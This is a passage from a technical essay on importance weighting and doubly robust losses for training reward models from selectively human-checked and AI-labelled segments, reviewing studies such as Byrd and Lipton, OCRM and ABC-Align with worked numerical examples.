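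*Comment* (2007), a published reply, describes the alternative that survey analysts favour, a small regression with importance weights. Its author believes that many analysts would use weights even with a model they thought correct, to protect against mistakes in it. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2015) argue in *What Are We Weighting For?* that describing a population calls for weights if the sample is unrepresentative, but that the usual reasons for weighting sometimes do not apply when estimating causal effects.

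Reward modelling is closer to description, because developers care about the predictions on ordinary segments rather than the meaning of any one parameter. One of Gelman's objections is also much weaker here, because survey weights usually include adjustments for nonresponse, whereas software that assigns checks can record the exact inclusion probabilities. His remedy is also easier to apply, since a risk-based rule may depend on only a risk score and a few other variables, but those variables must then be available for every segment the reward model scores.

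### Which case a reward model is in

Full fine-tuning updates all of a language model's parameters. Ge and colleagues argue that such large models can represent almost any relation and are therefore approximately well-specified. This is plausible, but their theorem does not cover these models. It assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that labels are plentiful relative to parameters. In their logistic regression example, the required number of labels grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, so 1,000 parameters would need around a trillion labels, although they say this requirement may be higher than necessary. In addition, a network that can fit every training label can do so without learning the right rates for other segments.

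Many developers instead train only a linear head on top of a frozen language model. Gogolashvili and colleagues list linear models among those that can remain misspecified however much data they get. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 claims, each with zero, one or two figures, and the head can only change its predicted error by a fixed amount per figure. Reviewers check 70 claims, including all those with two figures, and the developer fits the head by least squares.

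| Figures in the claim | Claims | Checked | True error rate | Predicted without weights | Predicted with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 470 | 20 | 10% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| One | 500 | 20 | 2% | 14.7% | 5.3% |
| Two | 30 | 30 | 30% | 25.8% | 2.4% |

Weights reduce the average squared error over all claims by about 70%, but they also reverse the slope, so the two-figure claims, which are the most likely to be wrong, get the lowest predicted error. These claims are only 3% of the output, and the weighted fit is less accurate on them because it fits the rest better. A policy trained on the weighted scores would earn more reward by adding figures. Without weights, the head correctly ranks two-figure claims as the riskiest but wrongly ranks claims with one figure as riskier than claims with none. Adding a feature that marks two-figure claims would make the model well-specified, so it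 could learn all three error rates without weights.

A reward model may receive only a short input, such as "It rose by 12% that year", which doesn't specify what rose or when. If the risk score also comes from that sentence alone, a flexible reward model still learns the correct average error rate for such sentences without weights. If the risk score comes from the whole document, the covariate-shift assumption can fail, and the reward model then needs the recorded weights, as with the bridge and the tunnel.

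The same is true when labels depend on facts outside the text and the selection rule uses those facts. Facts can also change. A claim about who holds an office may be right when a reviewer checks it and wrong a year later, and weighting by inclusion probabilities cannot correct for that.

### Comparing the two fits as a test

A well-specified model learns the same thing with or without weights, so a developer can check the specification by training both ways and comparing the results. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) calls a fitted quantity well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. A quantity can meet this definition even if the model is not fully correct. For example, the slope of a line is well-specified if the average outcome follows the line, whatever the noise around it looks like. *maars* (2021) presents a software package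 based on this work, which reweights the data along one input at a time and plots how the fitted coefficients change across many resampled datasets. A team could do the same with the risk score.

A Hausman-type test checks whether the gap between the weighted and unweighted fits is larger than chance would explain. For the single-rate model in the running example, the gap is 24.4 − 4.8 = 19.6 points, about seven times its standard error of 2.7 points. If the high-risk error rate were 6%, the gap would be 2.8 points with a standard error of 2.3, which could easily be chance. At that sample size, weighting made little difference to the typical error anyway.

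The standard errors need to account for clustering. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026), a study of childcare providers, corrects its own Hausman comparison because the original calculation did not account for the survey's clustered sampling. Segments from the same long output also form a cluster, since one misunderstanding can cause several errors. The study also adds terms for the sampling weights to the unweighted model and tests whether they help predict the outcome. If they do, selection carries information that the model lacks.

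Comparing individual parameters is pointless for a large reward model, but a team can compare the scores that the weighted and unweighted versions give to the same random set of unlabelled segments. It should also train each version several times with different random seeds, to see how much the scores vary when the weighting stays the same.

A clear gap between the weighted and unweighted fits can come from a misspecified model or from selection on information missing from the model's inputs. The team can add the missing input or keep the weights. To choose between the fits, it can use the weighted cross-validation that Kimura and Hino describe, which multiplies each held-out loss by its importance weight and gives a nearly unbiased estimate of the population risk. They also cite experiments in which weighted estimates of the risk were consistently too low, so a separate random test sample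 is safer if the team can collect one.

Finding no gap between the weighted and unweighted fits is weaker evidence. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) points out that a misspecified model can look correct over a narrow range of inputs, because simple approximations work better there. If reviewers check only segments with high risk scores, a straight line may fit those segments well with any weights and still be wrong about segments with low scores. A network flexible enough to fit every label can also give similar results with and without weights, even when both versions are wrong about the segments that nobody checked.

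## Why weights lose their effect in large neural networks

The linear head that scored claims by their number of figures could not score every claim correctly, and the weights determined where its errors fell. A large neural network often avoids this trade-off because it can fit every label in its training set.

The weighted loss is a sum of losses, each multiplied by a positive weight. If some parameter setting brings every loss to zero, it minimises the sum whatever the weights are. In the running example, a network with millions of parameters could memorise all 100 labelled segments. Multiplying a low-risk segment's loss by 45 would then change nothing, because 45 × 0 is 0. Many parameter settings fit the labels perfectly but produce different outputs for the 900 segments nobody checked. The training procedure determines which of these settings the network ends up with.

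### The maximum-margin boundary

Classifiers and reward models usually train on logistic loss (log loss for a yes-or-no label), which approaches zero but never reaches it. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss by repeatedly changing the parameters in small steps, can therefore always reduce it a little further by making the parameters larger.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, start from a theorem by Soudry and colleagues about linear models trained on separable data, which a straight boundary can divide without error. As training continues, the model's boundary approaches the maximum-margin boundary, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest points on either side and depends only on the positions of those points.

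*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) explains why the weights lose their effect. Giving a segment a weight of 45 has the same effect on the loss as including 45 copies of it. All the copies lie in the same place, so they don't move the widest gap.

To see how the effect fades, suppose a reward model reads one number from each segment and is trained on two labelled segments, a correct one at 0 with a weight of 45 and a wrong one at 1 with a weight of 1.25. The model predicts an error when the number is above a cut-off between 0 and 1. The steepness is how sharply its score changes with the number. The table gives the cut-off with the lowest logistic loss at each steepness.

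| Steepness | Cut-off without weights | Cut-off with weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At first the heavily weighted correct segment pushes the cut-off well towards the wrong segment. For a correctly classified segment, the logistic loss is roughly e^(−margin), where the margin is the steepness times the distance to the cut-off. One weight is 36 times the other, which has the same effect as reducing the margin of the more heavily weighted segment by ln 36, or about 3.6. That reduction is large when the margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

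In this limit, the skew in the training set also matters less. A group of 80 high-risk labels no longer has more influence than a group of 20 low-risk ones merely because it is larger. But the selection rule still determines which sentences are labeled. If the maximum-margin boundary would have depended on an ordinary sentence that no reviewer read, reweighting the other labels cannot make up for its absence.

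### How the effect fades in trained networks

The theorem covers only linear models, so Byrd and Lipton tested whether ordinary networks behave similarly. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. By the end, that number showed no clear relation to the weights.

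The differently weighted networks also agreed about individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure is slightly inflated because each weighting's label was a majority vote over nine networks, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, a 256-fold change in weight seems to have affected the labels little more than a new random seed did.

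The effect of the weights also faded with text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the most extreme weights, the share of pairs that BERT called paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. The networks in the image experiments also converged long after they had fitted every training label.

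Some common training choices change this result. L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of the weighting's effect, probably because it stops the parameters from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and does not penalise large parameters, restored none of it. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect in a deeper image network, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. They point out that with L2 regularisation, the strength of the penalty determines how much of the weighting takes effect, although the two have no obvious connection.

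The classes in these experiments were balanced, so the weights had no skew to correct. Byrd and Lipton therefore also removed some images of one class and weighted the loss to compensate. Removing the images made the networks assign more test images to the larger class, and the weights did not restore the balance.

A team can apply its importance weights by repeating heavily weighted segments or by discarding lightly weighted ones. Repeating segments is equivalent to weighting the loss, so its effect should fade in the same way. Discarding segments changes which ones the network trains on, and its effect can last. Byrd and Lipton suggest this kind of subsampling as an alternative when the training set is large. In the running example, it would discard all but about two of the 80 high-risk labels.

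### What the weights still determine

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out a theory for these observations. For a linear model on separable data, they prove that after t steps of gradient descent

distance from the maximum-margin direction ≤ constant × (log n + KL(p* ‖ w) + M) / (γ* × log t)

Here n is the number of labels, γ* is the maximum margin and M limits how large or small the weights can be. The weights w are scaled to add up to 1, and KL(p* ‖ w) measures how far they are from p*, which gives each labelled point's share in determining the maximum-margin boundary. Points far from the boundary have a share of zero.

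The weights appear only in the numerator of the bound, so they affect how fast the model approaches the boundary but not which boundary it approaches. Weights concentrated on the points nearest the boundary make the bound smaller. There is no particular reason to expect importance weights to be concentrated there, because they reflect how rarely reviewers check a kind of segment, not how hard it is to classify. The denominator grows so slowly that halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, which helps explain why the weights' effect lasts so long in practice.

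If no straight boundary separates the data, the weights have a permanent effect. Xu and colleagues divide the data into the largest part that a linear model can separate and a remainder that it cannot. On the separable part, the weights don't affect the direction of the solution. On the remainder, the weighted loss has a single best solution that depends on the weights, and gradient descent converges to it.

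For neural networks, they prove that the margin approaches the same maximum for any bounded weights if the network separates the training data and the regularisation is very weak. The proof also requires technical conditions that many real networks do not meet, such as having no bias terms (constants added inside each layer). Their own experiments used tiny models on artificial data, so Byrd and Lipton's results are better evidence that ordinary networks behave this way.

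Fitting every label does not remove the cost of a skewed sample. Xu and colleagues also bound a network's error rate on the population, and for a network that separates the training data, the main term is proportional to

√d₂ / (γ × √n)

where γ is the margin the network has reached and d₂ is the average squared importance weight. In the running example, d₂ is about 4.1, so the skew doubles this term, as it did in the bound of Cortes and colleagues. The doubling comes from the mismatch between labels and population, and it remains whether or not the developer weights the loss.

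### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to how quickly the logistic loss falls. They propose a polynomial-tailed loss, which falls more slowly once a point is well on the correct side of the decision boundary. In their experiments, they used a version that equals 1/margin for margins of at least 1.

With this loss, the weights keep their effect as the parameters grow. Doubling all the margins halves every loss, so the relative importance of the points stays the same. In the example with two segments, the best cut-off is 0.86 at every steepness in the table, because the heavily weighted segment keeps a margin √36 = 6 times as large as the other's. For linear models on separable data, Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent tends towards the direction that minimises the sum of weight / margin, so the weights still affect the result however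 long training continues.

They also studied which weights work best when one class has τ times as many training examples as the other but the test data are balanced. The usual importance weight for the rarer class would be τ, but their proof uses about τ³, which keeps the two classes' influence on the parameters roughly equal during training. Under their assumptions, which include far more dimensions than examples, the error rate then goes to zero as the problem grows if the classes are far enough apart. With severe imbalance, the maximum-margin boundary has an error rate of at least one in eight.

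Weights of τ make the training loss an unbiased estimate of the test loss, but in Wang and colleagues' simulations, weights of τ³ gave a lower test error. A team that chooses weights only to keep its estimate unbiased may therefore choose poor weights for training. The simulations show this difference between estimation and training more clearly than the fading effect does.

Wang and colleagues tested the polynomial-tailed loss on two image tasks, training past the point where the networks fitted every label. One task was to tell cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs. The other was to classify hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the rarest of four groups had only 33 training images. When both losses used importance weights, the polynomial-tailed loss gave higher test accuracy than the standard loss on each task. Raising the weights to a power of 1.5 or 2 increased this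 advantage but made little difference to the standard loss.

Simpler remedies also did well. Stopping training early improved the accuracy of both weighted losses, and discarding examples to balance the groups was highly competitive. On the cat and dog data, one earlier method scored about two points higher than the polynomial-tailed loss after extensive tuning, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

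A polynomial-tailed loss that improves image classification may not give better rewards. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss lets a developer convert a difference in reward into the probability that a reviewer prefers one answer, and this conversion no longer holds if the developer changes the loss. The policy also trains on the size of the reward, not only on whether it lies above or below a boundary.

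### Selection bias against overfitting

Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting for selection can even make a network slightly worse. They trained models on actively chosen labels, using either an unweighted loss or one of their two unbiased estimators, PURE and LURE, and measured each model's loss on the population.

The corrective weights clearly helped linear regression on curved artificial data. The selection rule favoured unusual points, which pulled the unweighted line away from the best fit. With the weights, a small number of labels gave a nearly optimal line.

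The other models were Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible parameter settings instead of a single one. They had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from MNIST, with unbalanced classes and some wrong labels. For a fixed network, the weights removed the bias from the estimated loss, and the estimate varied no more than the unweighted one. But when Farquhar and colleagues used the same weights in training, the test loss became slightly worse and accuracy fell a little more. Networks trained with the weights were also slightly worse on pictures of clothing and on digits with balanced classes, and about equal when the team used a different type of Bayesian network.

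Farquhar and colleagues attribute the weights' loss of effect to two opposing errors in the training loss. Active selection favours hard examples, which makes the training loss too high as an estimate of the population risk. Overfitting makes it too low, because the network has adapted to the examples it trained on. Suppose a network's population risk is 0.50, and its loss on randomly chosen training examples would be 0.30. If the chosen examples are harder than average, the loss might be 0.45. Weights that remove the effect of the selection would lower it to 0.30, which is further from the population risk.

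Their measurements partly fit this account. For linear regression, overfitting was small compared with the selection bias, so removing the selection bias removed most of the error. For the networks trained on digits, the two biases were of similar size and opposite sign. For the networks trained on pictures of clothing, overfitting was much larger than the selection bias, so the correction should have made little difference, yet the corrected networks were slightly worse. This may be because the estimates for clothing were noisier.

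Another gap is that training depends on differences in loss between parameter settings, not on the overall level of the loss. If selection raised the loss of every setting by the same amount, training would produce the same network. Two errors that cancel for the finished network may not have cancelled for the other parameter settings. Farquhar and colleagues describe the selection bias as an improvised form of regularisation. This is plausible, but the measured sizes of the two biases do not show that the selection bias helped in this way.

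Risk-based checking would often produce errors with the same signs as in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. In the running example, a reward model that has learned the true error rates has a log loss of 0.51 on checked segments and 0.15 on all segments, so selection makes the loss look much too high. With only 100 labels, a large network would also overfit heavily. But Farquhar and colleagues chose examples on which the network's plausible settings disagreed, whereas a risk score may choose obvious errors from which the reward model learns little. They also used small image classifiers and relatively few labels. Their results therefore justify comparing weighted and unweighted training, but not expecting unweighted training to do better.

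They expect the correction to be more useful when a model overfits little, the classes are very unbalanced, and the selection rule concentrates on points with high loss. It matters less if ordinary use will differ from the training population anyway. They see little downside, and usually a benefit, in using the weights to test a finished model on labels it did not train on.

### Do reward models fit all their labels?

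The argument about separable data also applies to comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry loss is a logistic loss on the difference between two rewards. The data are separable if the reward model can give the preferred answer the higher reward in every training pair. Once it does so, further training mostly increases the differences in reward, and the weights matter less and less.

Developers probably stop training many reward models well before that point. They often train for only one or a few epochs, partly to avoid overfitting, and reviewers disagree about many of the labels. When a reward model still gets a quarter of its training pairs wrong, fitting some pairs better can mean fitting others worse, so weights can change what it learns. Byrd and Lipton's experiments support this. The weights had a strong effect early in training, and with BERT the effect disappeared only after far more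 epochs than usual.

Weights can lose their effect even when some labels are wrong. Byrd and Lipton flipped the labels of 5% of their cat and dog images, and the weights still had little effect after long training, because the network memorised the flipped labels too. A network cannot memorise the labels when identical inputs have different ones. Suppose the sentence "It rose by 12% that year" appears in two documents, and reviewers mark it correct in one and wrong in the other. If the reward model sees only the sentence, it has to give both copies the same score. With weights of 45 for the correct copy and 1.25 for the wrong one, the best prediction is a 2.7% chance of error, compared with 50% without weights, however large the network is and however long it trains.

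A developer can check which situation applies by measuring how well the reward model fits its own training labels. If it fits nearly all of them, the weights probably have little influence left. The developer could then stop training earlier, but the correction would depend on when training stops. Wang and colleagues chose their stopping point by weighted accuracy on held-out examples, which fits the purpose of the weights but requires enough held-out labels from the rarely checked groups. With the 20 low-risk labels in the running example, a single label could determine the choice.

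RLTHF's gains are indirect evidence that weights can affect reward models, because repeating a human label four times amounts to giving it a weight of four. But the reported comparison did not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of leaving out doubtful AI labels.

Weights can also be wrong before training begins. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that any method must turn text into numbers, and that the estimator omits any variable missing from those numbers. The paper relates the strength of these omitted variables to limits on how well a language model performs when the data change. Recorded inclusion probabilities would correct the weights but not supply the missing information.

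### Reweighting a reward model as the policy changes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama tested weighted training on reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The skew in their setting comes from changes in the policy, not from a risk score. The reward model learns from the starting policy's answers but has to score new answers as the policy changes. Its scores can then keep rising while the quality of the answers stalls or falls.

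The team's method, OCRM, retrains the reward model on the same labelled pairs, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. For a pair of answers A and B, the weight is

(current policy's probability of A × its probability of B) / (starting policy's probability of A × its probability of B)

These probabilities can be computed directly from the two policies and don't need to be estimated, much as a checking system can record its inclusion probabilities. Training then alternates between updating the policy for 100,000 samples and retraining the reward model with new weights. From the second round on, the penalty that limits drift keeps the policy close to its latest version instead of the starting one.

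The team tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot answers. They used a larger reward model instead of human reviewers to label the training pairs and judge the results. The table shows how often this model scored the trained policy's answer higher than a reference answer.

| Task and policy | Standard training | OCRM, two rounds | OCRM, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
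| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

OCRM beat standard training in every row, by large margins on summaries and small ones on chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The labels contained no noise, because they always marked the answer that the larger reward model scored higher as the better one. In a separate test on summaries, GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results, and the win rate rose from 57.0% with standard training to 70.4% after three rounds.

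It is much less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a single-run comparison on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Changing only the reference point of the penalty and keeping the original reward model reached 67.5%. The retrained reward model would therefore account for about one to four points, and repeated runs of the same method differed by about two or three points. The comparison also lacks a version that retrains the reward model without weights, so even that gain could come from the retraining rather than the weights.

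The weights in these experiments were also nearly equal. Probability ratios for whole answers can be enormous or tiny because small changes multiply over a hundred or more tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes). The team therefore limited the ratios to at most 10 and then raised them to the power 0.001. Under this formula, no weight can exceed about 1.002, and a pair that has become a million times less likely still has a weight of 0.99. Some ratios can be far more extreme than that, but the formula still removes most of the correction. If the weights were the main cause of the improvement, stronger ones should have made a consistent difference. When the team removed the limit of 10 and tried powers from 0.001 to 0.03, the win rate moved between 70.0% and 74.3% with no steady trend, against 64.4% for standard training.

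Unflattened weights did work in the team's small demonstration. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to represent the true reward everywhere. Retraining the reward model with these weights made it more accurate near the current policy's choices. After three rounds, the policy was close to the best possible, while standard training stalled.

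## Combining AI labels on every segment with human labels on a few

Importance weights let one labelled segment represent many others, but they add no information about those others. An AI judge can cheaply label all 1,000 segments in the running example as correct or wrong. It will mislabel some, so the developer uses the human labels to measure and correct for its errors.

### The doubly robust loss

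Write ℓᵢ(AI) for the reward model's loss on segment i when the AI judge supplies the label, and ℓᵢ(human) for its loss on the label a human gives or would give. As before, Sᵢ is 1 if a human checks the segment and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is its inclusion probability. The doubly robust loss is

(1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(AI) + (1/N) × Σ (Sᵢ / πᵢ) × [ℓᵢ(human) − ℓᵢ(AI)]

The first part trusts the judge on every segment. The second part uses the checked segments to estimate how far that trust is misplaced. Over repeated draws, Sᵢ / πᵢ averages 1, so for a fixed reward model the average is

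(1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(AI) + (1/N) × Σ [ℓᵢ(human) − ℓᵢ(AI)] = (1/N) × Σ ℓᵢ(human) = population risk

The AI losses cancel, so even a very inaccurate judge cannot bias the loss. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) uses this loss to build confidence intervals from deliberately selected labels. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) credits this kind of estimator to 1976 work by Cassel and colleagues.

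"Doubly robust" refers to a second safeguard. If the inclusion probabilities are wrong, the loss is still right on average provided that the judge's loss is right on average for every kind of segment, because the difference in brackets then averages zero. With log loss, the judge needs to give probabilities to meet this condition. If 2% of some kind of sentence are wrong, a judge that gives each one a 2% chance of error meets it, but a judge that calls them all correct does not. (Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, use the same name for a method that needs either its model of human preferences or its reference policy to be right.)

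The judge must not have been trained on the human labels used to correct it. A judge trained on those labels will agree with them unusually often, so the correction will be too small for its errors on other segments. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping and show on housing data that it makes confidence intervals too narrow. A team that retrains its judge after each round of checks can avoid the problem by training the judge on one half of the labels and correcting it with the other.

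### What the judge adds in the running example

Suppose the judge catches nine of the 18 low-risk errors and raises no false alarms. The AI labels then account for those nine with certainty, and the 20 low-risk checks only have to estimate how many errors the judge missed. Each missed error that reviewers find still adds 45 to the estimated count, but they find such errors half as often because there are nine to find instead of 18.

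| Judge's performance on the 900 low-risk segments | Standard deviation of the estimated number of low-risk errors |
|---|---|
| Catches no errors, no false alarms | 28 |
| Catches half, no false alarms | 20 |
| Catches half, 9 false alarms | 28 |
| Catches half, 44 false alarms | 48 |

An AI judge that catches no errors doesn't improve the estimate. Even a low false-alarm rate does harm, because correct segments are so common. With 882 correct low-risk segments, a 1% rate produces about nine false alarms, enough to cancel the whole gain from the AI labels. A 5% rate makes the estimate much noisier than using human labels alone.

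Prediction-powered inference is the version of this method for human labels drawn at random. Song and colleagues show that when human labels are scarce, it improves the estimate of an average such as the error rate only if the variance of the AI labels is less than twice their covariance with the human labels. A later refinement multiplies the AI losses by a number λ between 0 and 1, both in the first part of the loss and in the correction. The loss stays unbiased, and a small λ limits the damage from a bad judge. In the last row of the table, the best λ is about 0.16, which lowers the standard deviation to about 27. But a developer has to estimate λ, which is hard to do well from 20 labels containing perhaps one disagreement.

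AI labels also change which segments people should check. Zrnic and Candès show that, for estimating an average, the best probability of checking a segment is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of segment. A segment that is very likely to be wrong may therefore need little checking if the judge reliably detects the error. Suppose the judge misses three of the 30 high-risk errors and nine of the 18 low-risk ones. The best split of 100 checks is then about 16 high-risk and 84 low-risk, which gives the estimated error rate a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.0 points for the original 80/20 split. Because nobody knows the judge's errors in advance, Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with random selection, which keeps the probability of checking a segment from falling close to zero when the judge is confident but wrong.

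These results are about estimating a few quantities. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025), which builds on the same method, states that its goal is to infer such quantities, not to make predictions. Training a reward model raises further problems.

### Doubly robust self-training

*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) applied this correction to training neural networks. In ordinary self-training, a teacher model labels the unlabelled data, and a new model trains on the teacher's labels and the human labels together. This corrects the teacher only on the segments that people checked. If people check 100 of every 1,000 segments, the teacher's errors on the other 900 stay in the loss, and collecting more segments at that ratio doesn't remove them.

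The loss uses the checked segments to estimate the AI teacher's errors. With 100 random checks among 1,000 segments, the difference between the human-label loss and the AI-label loss on each checked segment gets a weight of 10. These differences are zero if the teacher is perfect, so the model effectively trains on 1,000 good labels. If the teacher is useless, the AI-label losses cancel in large samples and the model learns from the human labels.

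Minimising this loss directly was unstable, so Zhu and colleagues multiplied the correction by a factor that rose from 0 to 1 during training. They tested several schedules on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The table shows the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Share of images with true labels | Pooled labels | Full correction throughout | Correction phased in |
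|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.0% | 28.4% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 37.6% | 38.1% | 40.2% |
| 70% | 43.8% | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| 90% | 47.7% | 48.5% | 50.4% |

The unbiased loss did barely better than pooling. Almost all the improvement came from phasing in the correction, which makes the loss biased for most of training. The comparison lacks a version that pools the labels but gradually raises the weight of the true ones, so some of the improvement may be due to the schedule rather than the correction. On a second task, detecting objects around a car, the method did better than pooling when a sixteenth of the labels were available (12.3 against 11.6 on a standard accuracy score) but worse when a quarter were (27.5 against 28.4).

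The formula suggests one reason for the instability. If the judge and the reviewer agree on a checked segment, the correction is zero and the segment counts once. If they disagree, a segment with importance weight w contributes

w × ℓ(human) − (w − 1) × ℓ(AI)

A low-risk error that the judge missed therefore counts as 45 errors and −44 correct segments. Bekker and colleagues derived the same negative weights for logs that record only errors, and their loss is identical to the doubly robust loss when the judge calls every segment correct. Under log loss, a network that can memorise this segment can lower its loss without limit by growing more certain that the segment is wrong. A handful of disagreements between the judge and humans can then dominate training, whereas ordinary importance weights stop mattering when a network fits every label.

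A judge may also be reliable on some kinds of segment and poor on others. Ruah, Sifaou and colleagues (2025) give each group of data its own λ in *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning*. They trained a network to aim a mobile-phone mast's beam at a device, using a teacher that ignored buildings. The teacher was exactly right for devices in view of the mast and often badly wrong for the rest. With 150 true labels, both pooling and the doubly robust loss did worse overall than training on the true labels alone. Tuning a single λ for all devices reduced it to zero, which discarded the accurate AI labels along with the inaccurate ones. Separate values of λ matched the best method in each group. Risk-based checking could also use a separate λ for each risk group, although a group with 20 labels gives little information for choosing it.

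### ABC-Align and the variance floor

Unbiased methods have a limit that more AI labels cannot remove. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, work it out for the gradient, which determines each training step. Their method computes three gradients:

- H, from the human labels on n checked segments
- J, from the AI labels on the same n segments
- K, from the AI labels on N other segments

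It then combines them with two adjustable numbers, a and b:

gradient estimate = a × H + b × K + (1 − a − b) × J

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives training on human labels alone, and setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives training on AI labels alone. Every unbiased method in this family has a = 1. The doubly robust loss sets b to N/(N + n), and an earlier method, PP-SSL, adjusts b during training.

The estimate has a bias of (1 − a) × B, where B is the average AI gradient minus the true gradient. When the human-checked segments are a random sample, J and K have the same average, so b affects only the variance.

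With a = 1, the variance cannot fall below S/n, where S is the part of the variation in the human-label gradient that the AI-label gradient on the same segments does not predict. A million extra AI labels leave this floor where it was. Lowering a gets below the floor at the cost of some bias. When AI labels are plentiful, the best choice is

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

and the mean squared error is then a × S/n. A judge with little bias, or a small number of human labels, calls for a low a. As the number of human labels grows, a approaches 1.

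The table shows the size of the effect for a reward model that predicts the same error rate for every segment and trains on squared loss. The true rate is 4.8%, people check 100 segments at random, AI labels are unlimited, and the judge raises no false alarms. Errors in the predicted rate are typical (root-mean-square) values, in percentage points.

| Labels | Judge catches half the errors | Judge catches 90% |
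|---|---|---|
| Human only | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| AI only | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Best unbiased combination | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Best combination with bias allowed | 1.3 (a = 0.71) | 0.4 (a = 0.33) |

An unbiased estimate can capture most of the gain from the weaker judge, but with the better judge it is worse than ignoring the human labels.

The best a depends on the judge's true bias, which the developer does not know, so ABC-Align adjusts a and b as training proceeds. It cannot choose the values that give the shortest gradient, because AI labels can shorten the gradient by hiding real errors that the model should correct. Frankel and colleagues remove this distortion by splitting the human-labelled batch in half and comparing the two halves. They prove that the resulting errors approach, on average, those of the best fixed a and b. The proof assumes that every training step draws new human labels. In practice,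 a team reuses a small pool of labels, and chance quirks in that pool do not average out over the steps.

### How ABC-Align performed

Frankel and colleagues first trained reward models on about 80,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, updating only the final scoring layer of a small Llama model. They kept the human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the pairs and simulated an AI judge on the rest by flipping 5%, 10% or 20% of the original labels. ABC-Align had the highest accuracy on held-out pairs in every combination. With 1% human labels and 20% of AI labels flipped, its accuracy was 77%, compared with 70% for PP-SSL and 64% for training on human labels alone.

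Random label flips are an easy kind of error because they pull every preference towards 50% without changing which answer wins. If people prefer one answer 95% of the time, a reward model trained on labels with 20% flipped learns a preference of 77%, which still puts the right answer first. Accuracy on pairs therefore reveals little of the bias that ABC-Align accepts. The bias would still affect a policy, because the difference in reward between those two answers falls from 2.9 to 1.2.

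A harder test used real reward models as judges. Their errors were concentrated on particular response styles, such as long or heavily formatted answers. People labelled 5% of the pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Human labels only | Pooled labels | PP-SSL | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| GPT-2-large | 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
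| Untrained scoring layer | 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align gave the best result with every judge, while pooling did worse than human labels alone with the two weakest judges. ABC-Align's five-point gain in the last row is puzzling, because that judge agrees with people no more often than a coin toss would, so its labels carry no information about their preferences. In theory, the best approach in that case is to rely on the human labels, as PP-SSL apparently did. The AI labels may have acted as regularisation, keeping the model from overfitting its few human labels. If so, part of the gain in the other rows may also come from this effect. The judge with 74% agreement also gave a better result than the one with 82%, and the reported figures have no error ranges.

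Another experiment makes it unclear how much the correction matters. With 5% human labels and 10% of AI labels flipped, Frankel and colleagues tried fixed values of a and b that add up to 1. The best result, about 69%, came from values close to a = 0.2 and b = 0.8. When a and b add up to 1, the gradient J drops out, so the judge's labels are never compared with human labels on the same segments. The method becomes ordinary pooling in which each human label counts about five times as much as an AI label, much like the repeated human labels in RLTHF. The adaptive method reached about 68%, and the best fixed unbiased setting about 67%. The 68% is also well below the 77% reported for fewer human labels and a noisier judge, and the paper's main text doesn't explain why.

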